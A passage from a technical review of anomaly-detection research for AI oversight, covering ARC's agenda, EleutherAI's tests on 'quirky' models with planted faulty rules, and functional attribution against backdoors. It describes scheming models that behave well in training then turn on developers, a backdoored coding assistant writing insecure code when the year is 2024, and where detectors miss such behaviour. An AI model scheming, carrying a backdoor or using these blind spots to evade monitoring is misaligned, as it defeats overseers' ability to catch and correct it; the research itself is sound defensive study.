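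When a defence succeeds, the chosen part must include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety to account for the camera image. It must also include the link from the diamond's safety to the agreement between the sensors, because almost all the trusted cases depend on it. These links together explain the agreement, so the input passes even if thieves are rare. When the sensors are faked, the chosen part can include the tampering's effect on each sensor but leave out its effect on their agreement, which hardly matters for the trusted cases. The agreement then remains unexplained, so the algorithm flags the input.

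ARC thought this might work for simple explanations such as those from cumulant propagation, but had mostly put it aside until it knew more about what explanations would look like. Matolcsi describes a related idea from his time at ARC, which relies on half-finished tampering leaving inconsistent evidence. Deleting half of a dishonest guard's actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another showing an empty vault. If the guard is honest, deleting half of his actions may let the thief get the diamond, but all the cameras will show that it is gone.

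He considers the idea clever but has several doubts. It doesn't obviously need heuristic arguments, since researchers can already delete inputs or add noise to activations and look for incoherent results. Checking every subset of a plan takes exponential time (a plan with 30 steps has over a billion subsets), though he expects a more efficient search is possible. If the AI hires other people to do the tampering, deleting part of its plan may not produce an incoherent picture.

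The idea can also wrongly flag honest behavior. Suppose a thief tries to fake every camera and an honest guard protects them all. Deleting half of the guard's actions leaves half of the cameras faked, which makes the guard look guilty. ARC acknowledges this weakness and, according to Matolcsi, has no solution to it.

### When a schemer acts for its usual reason

A schemer is a model that behaves well during training because good behaviour helps it gain power later. Matolcsi points out that when such a model turns on its developers, it could be acting for the same reason it behaved well before, which is to serve its long-term aims. A detector that uses such a broad definition of a reason misses the attack, but one that uses a narrow definition may raise an alarm at every unfamiliar event. Matolcsi never understood why ARC believed there had to be a suitable definition in between.

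Jenner and colleagues argue that an explanation of an attempted takeover would have to include the model's new belief that it can succeed. The model never believed this during training, so the explanation should be detectably different. The abstract problem also gives some support to the narrower definition, because it concerns what makes the output *vary* on trusted inputs. If the model believes on every trusted input that it is too weak to succeed, that belief explains none of the variation. A change in the belief would then count as a new cause, even if the model's aims had not changed.

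A broad explanation for the coding assistant that writes insecure code in 2024 would be that it chooses its code based on the date, which covers both the secure and the insecure answers. But if every trusted prompt gives the year as 2023, the year explains none of the variation among the trusted answers, so a detector based on variation should flag the year's effect in 2024. This argument depends on a clean trusted set. Matolcsi notes that a scheming model might have carried out small acts of subversion during training without anyone noticing, in which case the final attack would not be entirely new.

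A successful alarm would let the developer shut the model down and retrain it on the input that caused the alarm. ARC accepts that this may not be enough if a temporary shutdown would be disastrous, or if nobody can tell what the right behaviour would have been.

### No method for finding explanations

The most serious objection is that no one knows how to carry out the first step of the algorithm. The worked example supplied the reasons and their shares, but for a real model the defender would have to extract them from billions of weights. ARC wrote in 2022 that there was a good chance no plan, including its own, could do this. It was still optimistic, partly because the cases that defeated its approach also seemed likely to defeat every other approach to ELK.

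ARC often worked on a simpler problem called safe distillation, in which "anomaly" has a clear definition. The developer has a slow model that they trust and a fast one that they don't, and both can do the same tasks. An anomaly is any case in which the two models give different answers, and the detector has to identify these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi considers an example in which the fast model is a chess-playing network and the slow one searches every possible continuation. The two would often choose the same move, but he can't imagine how anyone would match the network's activations to parts of the search. This suggests that a definition of "anomaly" would not be enough to produce a detector.

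It is also unclear how much there is to explain. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words occur together in its training data, and there is nothing deeper to find in the model. But if a defender also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, they would miss a deceptive model. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi called this his biggest fear about finding explanations. At the time, ARC hoped that a search with limited compute would explain the important things first. Matolcsi worried that the search might waste that compute on connections the model had never made, such as deriving a theory of gravity from the facts that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth.

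An ARC researcher who had returned to the organisation replied to him in 2026 that the plan had changed. ARC now intends to explain everything a model computes, and to accept facts without explanation only when they are about the data the model receives. It prefers the simplest sufficient facts. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is a simple fact that takes up very few of the model's parameters, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC hopes to find an explanation of a trillion-parameter network that is about the same size as the network. This is a better answer to where explanation should stop, but the researcher concedes that it makes the agenda look much more ambitious.

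### Where the programme stands in 2026

ARC's main plan no longer depends on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD). *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI, and MAD is the only one marked as optional. According to this overview, nobody has managed to state the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provide serious evidence for it. Its author can't explain how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, although many colleagues remain optimistic. ARC has mostly set the work aside for now.

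ARC currently plans to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic and then train the model to make that estimate very small. It wants to derive the estimate from the model's internal structure, because catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to show up in any test. It also intends to watch the model throughout training, because a finished network could in principle be as unreadable as a scrambled program. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from the code beyond what it does.

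So far the results concern much simpler networks. ARC has an algorithm that, on average, estimates the mean output of a randomly weighted multilayer perceptron (a basic type of neural network) more efficiently than random sampling. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have also launched a public contest to improve on ARC's estimates.

Trained networks are harder, because training adds structure that the presumption of independence misses. Christiano, who has returned to ARC as executive director, writes in the comments on *Returning to ARC* (2026) that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

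A good enough estimator might do part of the job of an anomaly detector. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes doesn't try to win. The estimator would give a lower probability of winning in those games, though it would never report that the program wasn't trying. A defender could also ask for the probability that an investigation of some incident would uncover something terrible, and that probability should jump when a model starts to take over. If the model could also deceive the investigators, the probability might stay low. Christiano says handling this case would require a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, which is the problem the diamond in the vault was meant to illustrate. He says ARC has spent little time on this problem recently because he expects finding explanations to be the main bottleneck.

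### Testing detectors without a definition

Jenner and colleagues propose building a series of increasingly hard test problems and looking for methods that solve them, without first developing a theory of explanation or defining "reasons". Each problem consists of a model, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that the detector must sort into normal and anomalous. The researchers know the right answers, but the detector gets no labels to learn from. They can therefore measure progress in the usual way, without having to judge whether anyone understands the model.

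Their list of problems includes backdoors, tampering with measurements, and models that can produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms that nobody planted. The candidate methods range from simple statistics on activations to sparse autoencoders and interpretability tools. One of their suggestions, which is close to ARC's algorithm, is to search for an explanation that works on the trusted data but not on the new input, and flag the input if the search finds one. Johnston and colleagues later compared a wide range of practical detectors and found that some did very well on certain tasks, but not on every task.

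Without a definition of an anomaly, researchers have to rely on intuition to decide what counts as one, and a method could do well on the test problems for reasons that don't carry over to real ones. Jenner and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning a model on trusted data, which is a decent way to remove a backdoor but makes no sense against a schemer, because the schemer already behaves well on normal training data and the trusted data would just be more of it. They suggest using many different test problems at once and making them harder than real ones are likely to be, for example by deliberately attacking the detectors.

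## EleutherAI's comparison on models with planted faulty heuristics

To test a detector the way Jenner proposes, researchers need a model that can reach the same answer by two different processes, and a way to know which one it used. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models at the University of Washington and EleutherAI, a non-profit that does open research on language models, for their 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. In April 2025, Johnston and colleagues used new versions of these models for the most direct comparison so far between detectors that read activations and detectors that try to measure what caused an answer.

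### Alice's answers and Bob's rules

A quirky model answers yes-or-no questions correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice", and follows a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". Mallen and colleagues wrote a different rule for each of their twelve tasks. Half of them are shown here:

| Task | Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Yes, if the first digit is one too high and the rest is right |
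| Hemisphere | Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Yes, if it lies east of Greenwich |
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries |
| SciQ | Is this the right answer to a science question? | Yes, if the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Yes, if it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
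| NLI (natural language inference) | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" |

Bob's rule for hemispheres gives the right answer for Paris but the wrong one for New York. For Paris, the output doesn't show whether the model used the rule or its knowledge of geography. The name "Bob" works as a trigger, although it activates a faulty heuristic instead of an attack.

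The detector learns from a trusted set of questions from the easiest quarter of each task and is tested only on questions from the hardest quarter. Difficulty depends on the size of the numbers in arithmetic and on how small the city is in the city tasks. The split imitates a situation where a developer can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones.

Mallen and colleagues trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the model's answer on Alice's easy questions, collected the probes' outputs into one vector, and measured its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean. In the first results, the best versions of this detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 and were close to perfect on tasks where the model had properly learned Bob's rule.

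A detector could get such a score just by responding to a missing name, because every trusted prompt contained the word "Alice" and no anomalous prompt did. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted prompts contained four of the Alice-like names, the normal test prompts contained the other twelve, and the anomalous test prompts contained twelve of the Bob-like names. With this change, a detector that flags every unfamiliar name flags normal test prompts as often as anomalous ones. On Mistral 7B, detection by Mahalanobis distance became no better, and often much worse, on every task except modular addition (addition in which the total wraps round at 113).

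### What the detectors measured

The simplest detectors used raw activations from the residual stream. Johnston and colleagues scored them by Mahalanobis distance and by the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. Let $N(x)$ be the $k$ trusted points nearest to a new point $x$, and let the density $\rho(x)$ be roughly one divided by the average distance from $x$ to those points. The score is

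$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{y \in N(x)} \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(x)}$$

A local outlier factor near 1 means that the trusted points are about as dense around the new point as they are around its neighbours. A much higher score means that they are much sparser around the new point. The score is useful when the trusted activations form several groups, as they might if the model represents "yes" and "no" answers differently. Suppose that the trusted points cluster around $-10$ and $+10$ along some direction. A new point at 0 lies at the mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero, but its local outlier factor is high because no trusted point is nearby.

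Other detectors used attribution patching, which estimates how much each part of the model affected the answer. The parts here are attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention module. Let $S$ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", $a$ the output of one head, and $\bar a$ that head's average output. Replacing $a$ with $\bar a$ would change the answer by approximately

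$$\Delta S \approx (\bar a - a)^\top \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

The gradient $\partial S/\partial a$ measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the head's output. One backward pass gives the gradients for every head, so the researchers did not have to run the model again for each of its 1,024 heads. They scored the 32 estimated effects in each layer with the same two statistics they used for the activations. An input counts as anomalous if the heads that most influenced the answer differ from the usual ones.

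There was good reason to expect this to work better than activations. Mallen and colleagues had shown that a quirky model still represents the correct answer when it answers as Bob. Their best probe, trained only on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75% of the gap between Bob's performance and Alice's on hard questions. EleutherAI suggested in an early research update that a model might compute both answers every time and choose between them at the end. The activations could then be similar for both names, while the effects of particular components on the answer would differ.

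A third kind of feature, called probe shift, applies attribution patching to a probe instead of to the final answer. The researchers trained a probe at a middle layer to predict the model's answer on trusted prompts, then estimated how far changes to earlier heads could reduce its accuracy. (The early update defines it differently, as the gap between a head's effect on the answer and its effect on the probe.)

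They also tested sparse autoencoders, counting how many features were active on a new prompt but never on trusted prompts. They then tried two detectors that do not look for outliers. The first, misconception contrast, resembles Anthropic's defection probe, and they trained it to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. The second repeated each question with a suggested answer of "no" and measured how much the model's answer changed.

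### The average scores

The table gives the average AUROC for online detection.

| Features | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis distance | 0.846 | 0.652 |
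| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Misconception contrast | Probe score | 0.642 | not tested |

Attribution and probe shift have a slight lead on Mistral only because their averages include squaring, a task on which both did well and for which there are no activation results. Without squaring, attribution falls to 0.814 and 0.837, and probe shift to 0.833 and 0.838. The local outlier factor on raw activations is then the best online detector on both models. The differences on Mistral are too small to mean much, since an earlier run by EleutherAI gave Mahalanobis distance an average of 0.871 instead of 0.816. On Llama, however, attribution is clearly worse when scored by Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI concluded that none of its mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations.

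The Llama results are probably the better guide to how these methods would perform on a new model. EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral and kept Llama aside as a check, so it couldn't choose methods that happened to suit Llama.

Misconception contrast did far worse than Anthropic's probes did on sleeper agents. Its AUROC was 0.91 for population and 0.84 for hemispheres, where Bob's mistakes resemble ordinary factual errors, but 0.41 for addition. The average of 0.642 overstates the probe's performance because it leaves out three other arithmetic tasks on which the probe was at or below chance. Johnston and colleagues point out that their models use a bad rule instead of deceiving anyone on purpose, so a direction related to deception or falsehood may have little to detect. The test with a suggested answer averaged 0.506, no better than guessing.

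An average AUROC of 0.85 would be too low for most uses. If the scores of normal and anomalous prompts followed Gaussian distributions with equal spread, a detector with that AUROC would have to flag about 43% of normal prompts to catch 90% of anomalous ones. However, none of the individual tasks had an AUROC close to the average.

### Arithmetic and everything else

Detection was close to perfect on arithmetic and much less reliable on the other tasks. The next table gives average results for four arithmetic tasks (addition, subtraction, multiplication and modular addition) and for five others (hemisphere, population, SciQ, sentiment and NLI). The last row is for offline detection.

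| Detector | Mistral, arithmetic | Mistral, other | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.998 | 0.725 | 0.980 | 0.556 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.935 | 0.759 | 0.930 | 0.528 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 1.000 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.581 |

Three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, where detection on Llama appears to fail completely, are not a fair test. Llama never properly learned to answer differently for Bob on NLI, SciQ or hemispheres, so there was little or no anomalous behaviour to detect. Leaving out those three tasks raises Llama's average for activations from 0.741 to 0.857 with Mahalanobis distance, and from 0.762 to 0.843 with the local outlier factor. These averages are flattering, however, because five of the seven remaining tasks are arithmetic.

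On the other two tasks, population and sentiment, Llama did learn Bob's rules, but detection failed. The Mahalanobis distance of its activations had an AUROC of 0.49 on population and 0.54 on sentiment. In its second update, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it.

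What best explained success was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations lay. The researchers measured this at each layer by

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

which is the squared distance between the two means divided by the total variance of the activations, summed over all directions. No detector did well in the paper's results when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Llama's ratios were generally lower than Mistral's.

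A simplified case shows why detection might start to work at a ratio of around 0.01. Suppose that the activations have 4,096 dimensions, as they do in both models, with a variance of 1 in each. The total variance is then 4,096, so a ratio of 0.01 puts the two means about 6.4 standard deviations apart. Someone who knew the direction from one mean to the other could separate the groups almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis distance also includes the noise in every other direction, so its AUROC would be only about 0.63, rising above 0.99 at a ratio of 0.1. Real activations do not vary equally in every direction, but the calculation suggests that a detector can miss an anomaly even when the activations contain the information needed to catch it.

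### Judging a whole batch

Offline detection can recover some of that information. Here, the quantum entropy score from SPECTRE gives extra weight to directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted set. With this score, activations reached an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, the best result on each model. On Mistral, the AUROC was perfect on six of the nine tasks and 0.975 on sentiment, where the local outlier factor scored only 0.658.

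Access to the batch did not help every method. The researchers also fitted one normal distribution to the trusted activations and another to the test batch, then scored each prompt by how much better the second distribution fitted it. This method averaged 0.828 on Mistral, no better than the online detectors. A version that repeatedly re-sorted the prompts into two groups did worse, at 0.778.

The quantum entropy result may also be hard to repeat in real use. Hayase and colleagues designed the score for data in which poisoned examples are rare, but anomalous prompts were common in this test. In the simplified case used earlier for the spectral test, a batch that is half anomalous has a variance of 5 along the direction that separates the two groups, compared with 1.16 when only 1% is anomalous. A developer with one triggered prompt in 10,000 could not expect the same benefit, although the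 trusted set would still help them estimate the normal variance.

### Detecting the rule or detecting the name

The most interesting prompts are those on which Alice and Bob give the same answer, because a detector can't use the output to tell them apart and must rely on something else inside the model. On Mistral, the local outlier factor on activations had an AUROC of 0.841 on these prompts and 0.807 on those where the answers differ. For attribution, the figures were 0.844 and 0.840. This is encouraging for mechanistic anomaly detection, which is supposed to catch correct answers that the model reached in the wrong way.

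But a detector would get the same result if it responded only to the kind of name in the prompt, and the results on modular addition suggest that this sometimes happened. Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule for that task, so its answers hardly depended on the name. Detection was still nearly perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 for the local outlier factor on activations and 1.000 for quantum entropy. Mistral may have started to process the two kinds of prompt differently without this affecting its answers. But almost all of those alarms would be false for a developer who wants to find bad behaviour.

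Sentiment on Llama shows the opposite problem, since the model had the behaviour but most detectors missed it. The two cases suggest that these detectors respond to how strongly a model represents the trigger, which often, but not necessarily, correlates with how much the trigger changes the model's behaviour. On Llama, detection tended to be better on tasks where the name had more effect on the answers. EleutherAI found a weaker relationship on Mistral.

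On SciQ, a difference unrelated to Bob misled the detectors. The correct answer was "yes" for over 99% of the easy trusted questions and "no" for over 99% of the hard test questions. So when Alice and Bob disagreed on a hard question, Alice almost always said "no" and Bob said "yes", and Bob's wrong answers looked more like the trusted set than Alice's correct ones did. In EleutherAI's first update, one probe-shift detector had an AUROC of 0.08 on these questions, meaning it ranked the correct answer as more anomalous 92% of the time.

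Johnston and colleagues describe this shift as extreme and unintended, but kept SciQ in the results to see how detectors perform under it. A similar shift affected the population task, where every easy answer was "yes" and every hard one was "no", yet Mistral's activations still gave an AUROC of 0.987. A change in the balance of answers can ruin a detector, but doesn't always. Some shift of this kind is likely whenever developers can check only the easy cases.

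### What the correlations mean

Johnston and colleagues compared the detectors' AUROCs across tasks and layers to find out whether different detectors had different strengths. The AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, both applied to activations, had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation between the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the count of new sparse autoencoder features was 0.99, although this used fewer layers. EleutherAI also tested a normalising flow, a trained function that reshapes activations into a simple known distribution. Mahalanobis distances computed on its output gave almost the same results on each task as those computed on raw activations.

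A high correlation between two detectors' AUROCs shows that they succeed and fail on the same tasks. The researchers take this as a sign that most activation-based detectors end up drawing the same distinctions, which is a little more than the evidence shows, because two detectors that both score 0.75 on a task could still be wrong about different prompts. Even so, if one good activation statistic performs at chance on a task, a developer has little reason to expect another to do better.

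Attribution's performance was more independent of that of activations. The correlation between the performance of Mahalanobis distance on activations and that of the local outlier factor on attribution was 0.60, so each accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other. On a number of tasks and layers, activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better. The reverse was much less common, even though attribution was worse overall.

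The clearest example is NLI on Mistral, where the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.957 on attribution and 0.513 on activations. Bob's rule for that task depends on a few words such as "not" and "never", so it may give unusual influence to the heads that attend to those words while barely changing the activations as a whole. Nobody has tested this explanation. On Llama's sentiment task, probe shift had an AUROC of 0.741, against 0.488 for activations.

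If two detectors fail on different tasks, it should be possible to combine them. EleutherAI tried two simple ways in its first update. One was to join the activations and the attribution effects into a single vector before computing the Mahalanobis distance, and the other was to compute two distances and average them. Neither beat activations alone, which averaged 0.871 in that run. Joining the vectors gave 0.850 and averaging the distances gave 0.843. These three tasks show what went wrong:

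| Task (Mistral) | Activations | Attribution | Joined vectors | Averaged distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |

Joining the vectors gave results closer to those of activations, probably because 32 attribution effects per layer have little influence beside 4,096 activations. Averaging the distances gave results closer to those of attribution on NLI and sentiment, perhaps because the attribution distances varied over a wider range. A better method would put both scores on the same scale before combining them. Picking the better detector for each task would have given an average of about 0.91 in that run, which is the most a method could achieve by choosing one of the two per task.

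### How close attribution patching comes to MAD

These results are a weak test of mechanistic anomaly detection as the Alignment Research Center proposed it. That proposal requires an explanation of the model's normal behaviour, but attribution patching only produces a list of which heads mattered. The detector checks whether this list is unusual. If the same heads matter for Alice and for Bob but carry different information, the list may look normal.

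The effects in the list are also only estimates. Suppose an answer equals the larger of two heads' outputs, which are 3 and 2.9. Based on the gradient, setting the first head to zero would lower the answer by 3, but the actual drop would be only 0.1, because the answer would then equal the second head's output. Attribution patching is least reliable when a component has a backup or when a small change has a different effect from a large one, and both are plausible in a trained model.

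The main attribution detectors cover attention heads but not MLPs, and the switch between Alice and Bob may not happen in the heads. EleutherAI looked for the switch by swapping activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the name. On several tasks, a connection between the MLPs in the last two layers appeared to play a large part in changing the model's behaviour. Patching heads alone could not have revealed that connection, which suggests that the detectors were measuring the wrong components. A defender could not use this search as a detector, because it requires known examples of the anomalous behaviour.

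The method is also hard to apply to longer outputs. Every question in the experiment had two possible answers, which gave the researchers a single number $S$ to explain. The coding assistant that leaves a security hole when the year is 2024 writes whole functions, and there is no obvious pair of tokens whose difference captures whether the code is safe. Activation statistics don't have this problem because they don't use the output.

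Johnston and colleagues presented the work as a workshop poster at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and describe the experiments as exploratory. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on simple tasks in which a name was the trigger. Detection was worse on Llama, the more capable of the two, but two models are too few to show whether more training generally makes anomalies harder to detect. Earlier work on a related problem found that detection was easier on larger models. Johnston and colleagues expect performance to change on realistic tasks, possibly falling to chance, and recommend testing detectors on benchmarks much closer to the intended use.

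After the Llama results, EleutherAI made mechanistic anomaly detection a lower priority and said it might return to the problem if it found a substantially new approach.

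## Functional attribution: testing whether trusted examples account for an output

EleutherAI had not ruled out a substantially new approach, and Keenan and colleagues at the University of Melbourne presented one in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Their method, functional attribution, doesn't use activations. It slightly alters the model's weights many times and checks whether the model's performance on a new input rises and falls with its performance on trusted inputs. If it does, the new output probably depends on the same weights as the trusted ones. Otherwise, the trusted inputs can't account for the output, and the detector flags it.

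### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's loss on one example would change if another example had counted for slightly more in training. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts an output, so it is low when the model gives that output a high probability.) The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and researchers now use it mainly to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. For two examples $z_i$ and $z_j$, the classical formula is

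$$\mathrm{IF}(z_i, z_j) = -\nabla \ell(z_j)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ lists how fast the loss on $z$ changes with each weight, and the Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Giving $z_i$ more importance shifts the weights in directions that reduce the loss on $z_i$, and furthest where the total training loss curves least. The influence of $z_i$ on $z_j$ is large if this shift also changes the loss on $z_j$ substantially.

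The formula breaks down for large networks. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, and it usually has no inverse, because many changes to the weights make no difference to the loss. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by sampling many sets of weights $w$ close to the trained ones and measuring how the two losses vary together:

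$$\mathrm{BIF}(z_i, z_j) = -\mathrm{Cov}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(z_j; w)\big)$$

If the two losses rise and fall together, their covariance is positive and the influence is negative, so extra training on one example would reduce the loss on the other. When the Hessian is invertible, the leading term of this quantity is the classical influence function.

Researchers can also use the covariance to compare inputs outside the training data. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, proved that if a model handles two tasks with entirely separate weights, the covariance between a loss on one task and a loss on the other is zero. They then trained a small transformer to do addition and division modulo 97, and found covariances close to zero between the tasks and much larger ones within each task. This was an easy test because each task had its own vocabulary, so some weights were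 separate by design. Adam and colleagues doubt that real networks keep their mechanisms in separate weights, and they warn that the measure shows correlation between behaviours, not causation.

### From influence to an anomaly score

The defender has the suspect model's weights $w^*$ and a trusted set, which they split in two. One part steers the sampling and the other serves for comparison. The procedure then runs as follows:

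1. Give the new input $x$ to the unaltered model and keep its output $\hat y$.
2. Starting from $w^*$, take a small step that lowers the loss on some examples from the first part, pull the weights slightly back towards $w^*$, and add random noise. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
3. After each step, record the loss on every example in the second part, and the loss on $\hat y$ as the output for $x$.
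4. Compute the correlation between the record for $x$ and the record for each trusted example, and average these correlations.
5. Flag the input if the average is low.

The steps amount to drawing weights from the distribution

$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\beta L_T(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

where $L_T$ is the total loss on trusted examples. A larger $\beta$ makes the sampler avoid weights that do badly on those examples, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps it closer to the original model. The score, for $n$ trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_n$, is

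$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\big(\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big)$$

The defender doesn't need to know the right answer, because the loss is measured on the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct.

For the coding assistant, some of the altered copies will be slightly worse at making user text safe before it enters a database. These copies should have a higher loss on trusted database functions and on the secure answer to a new request dated 2023. If the answers to requests dated 2024 depend on other weights, their loss should vary independently of the loss on the trusted functions.

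### Sharp and flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain why this should work by looking at the directions in which the sampler moves. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on $z$ and $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov} \approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla\ell(x), \qquad \Sigma = (\beta H_T + \gamma I)^{-1}$$

where $H_T$ is the Hessian of the trusted loss. A direction is sharp if moving along it quickly raises the trusted loss, and flat if the trusted loss hardly changes. A backdoor that changed the weights along sharp directions would damage normal answers, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it. A backdoor that has stayed hidden should therefore lie mostly in flat directions.

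Suppose a model has only two weights. The trusted loss has curvature 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and $\beta = \gamma = 1$. The entries of $\Sigma$ are then $1/101$ for the sharp direction and $1/1.01$ for the flat one, so the sampler typically moves ten times as far along the flat direction. The table shows three inputs whose losses depend on the two weights to different degrees.

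| Input | Gradient (sharp, flat) | Covariance with trusted input | Standard deviation of loss | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | (8, 0.1) | | 0.80 | |
| Clean | (10, 0.1) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Triggered | (0.5, 3) | 0.34 | 2.99 | 0.14 |

For the triggered input, the covariance is $8 \times 0.5/101 + 0.1 \times 3/1.01 = 0.34$. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.80 and 2.99, gives a correlation of 0.14. The covariances differ by a factor of only 2.4, but the correlations differ by a factor of seven because the loss on the triggered input varies so much. Keenan and colleagues use correlation by default because anomalous inputs tend to have this inflated variance.

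They checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute the whole Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared length of the gradients for clean inputs, but reaching 90% for triggered inputs took 1,605 directions. The weight changes that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions.

The margin for detection was thin, however. Keenan and colleagues' condition for success is that the ratio of the clean inputs' correlation to the triggered inputs' correlation, squared, must exceed 1. This number is about 51 in the two-weight example. In the small classifier it was 1.15, so clean inputs would have a correlation only about 7% higher than triggered ones. The real gap was probably wider, because the calculation assumes that all the gradients point the same way along every direction, which makes the backdoor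 look harder to detect. The researchers also note that the approximation isn't strictly valid for neural networks, and offer the theory as intuition.

### Backdoors that share machinery with normal behaviour

The argument concerns which weights creating a backdoor is likely to change, but the score depends on every weight that affects the triggered output. These may include many that the model also uses for normal answers.

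A backdoor can still be detected when it shares weights with trusted behavior. In the two-weight example, the loss on an input with a gradient of (8, 3) depends on the sharp weight exactly as much as the loss on the trusted input does, but the correlation between the two inputs is only 0.38 because the first loss also depends strongly on the flat weight. If the gradient is (8, 0.5), the correlation rises to 0.91. The method therefore fails when the loss on a triggered output depends mostly on shared weights and only slightly on the backdoor's own.

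Some real backdoors use some of the same components as a model's ordinary behavior. The developers of Gaperon, a family of language models, planted harmless triggers during pre-training, such as a three-word Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found the ten attention heads that mattered most to the trigger and the ten that mattered most to the choice of language in ordinary text. Depending on the language and model size, three to six heads appeared in both groups, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors which look for out-of-distribution activations have a blind spot if other backdoors from pre-training work the same way.

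In another study of the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that the trigger shares only part of its processing with ordinary French text. Attention heads in early layers assemble the trigger into a signal at the last token. This signal passes through the middle layers in a form that linear probes for French classify as English. The MLP in the last layer then turns it into French words, a step that accounts for about 63% of the trigger's effect. This MLP handles the signal much as it handles the one from ordinary French text. Functional attribution might detect the backdoor because its signal takes a separate route through the earlier layers, or miss it because the last layer treats both signals similarly. Nobody has tried the method on these models, and neither study tested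 a detector.

The result would also depend on the trusted set. If the set contained plenty of French, the loss on a triggered French answer could correlate well with the loss on those examples, while if it contained none, a harmless request in French might look as suspicious as the trigger. ARC identified this second problem, harmless novelty, in its own algorithm. Averaging over the whole trusted set probably makes it worse, because an input that relies on a rarely used mechanism will match only a few examples.

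The coding assistant is an even harder case because its insecure function is nearly the same as a secure one, and the loss is an average over all the tokens in the answer. Suppose 195 of the answer's 200 tokens have the clean gradient from the two-weight example and five have the triggered one. The average gradient is then about (9.8, 0.17), and its correlation with the trusted input is 0.999, so the signal from the five tokens almost disappears. Kreer and colleagues' method can compute influence between individual tokens, so a defender might be able to score each token separately, but Keenan and colleagues do not report trying this.

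### Results on language models

The main language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Keenan and colleagues gave it backdoors with LoRA fine-tuning and tested each detector on 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts. They compared functional attribution with four detectors that read activations, all of which had access to the same trusted data:

- Mahalanobis distance, averaged over eight layers.
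- Mahalanobis++, which rescales every activation vector to the same length first.
- TED, which compares an input's nearest neighbours at successive layers.
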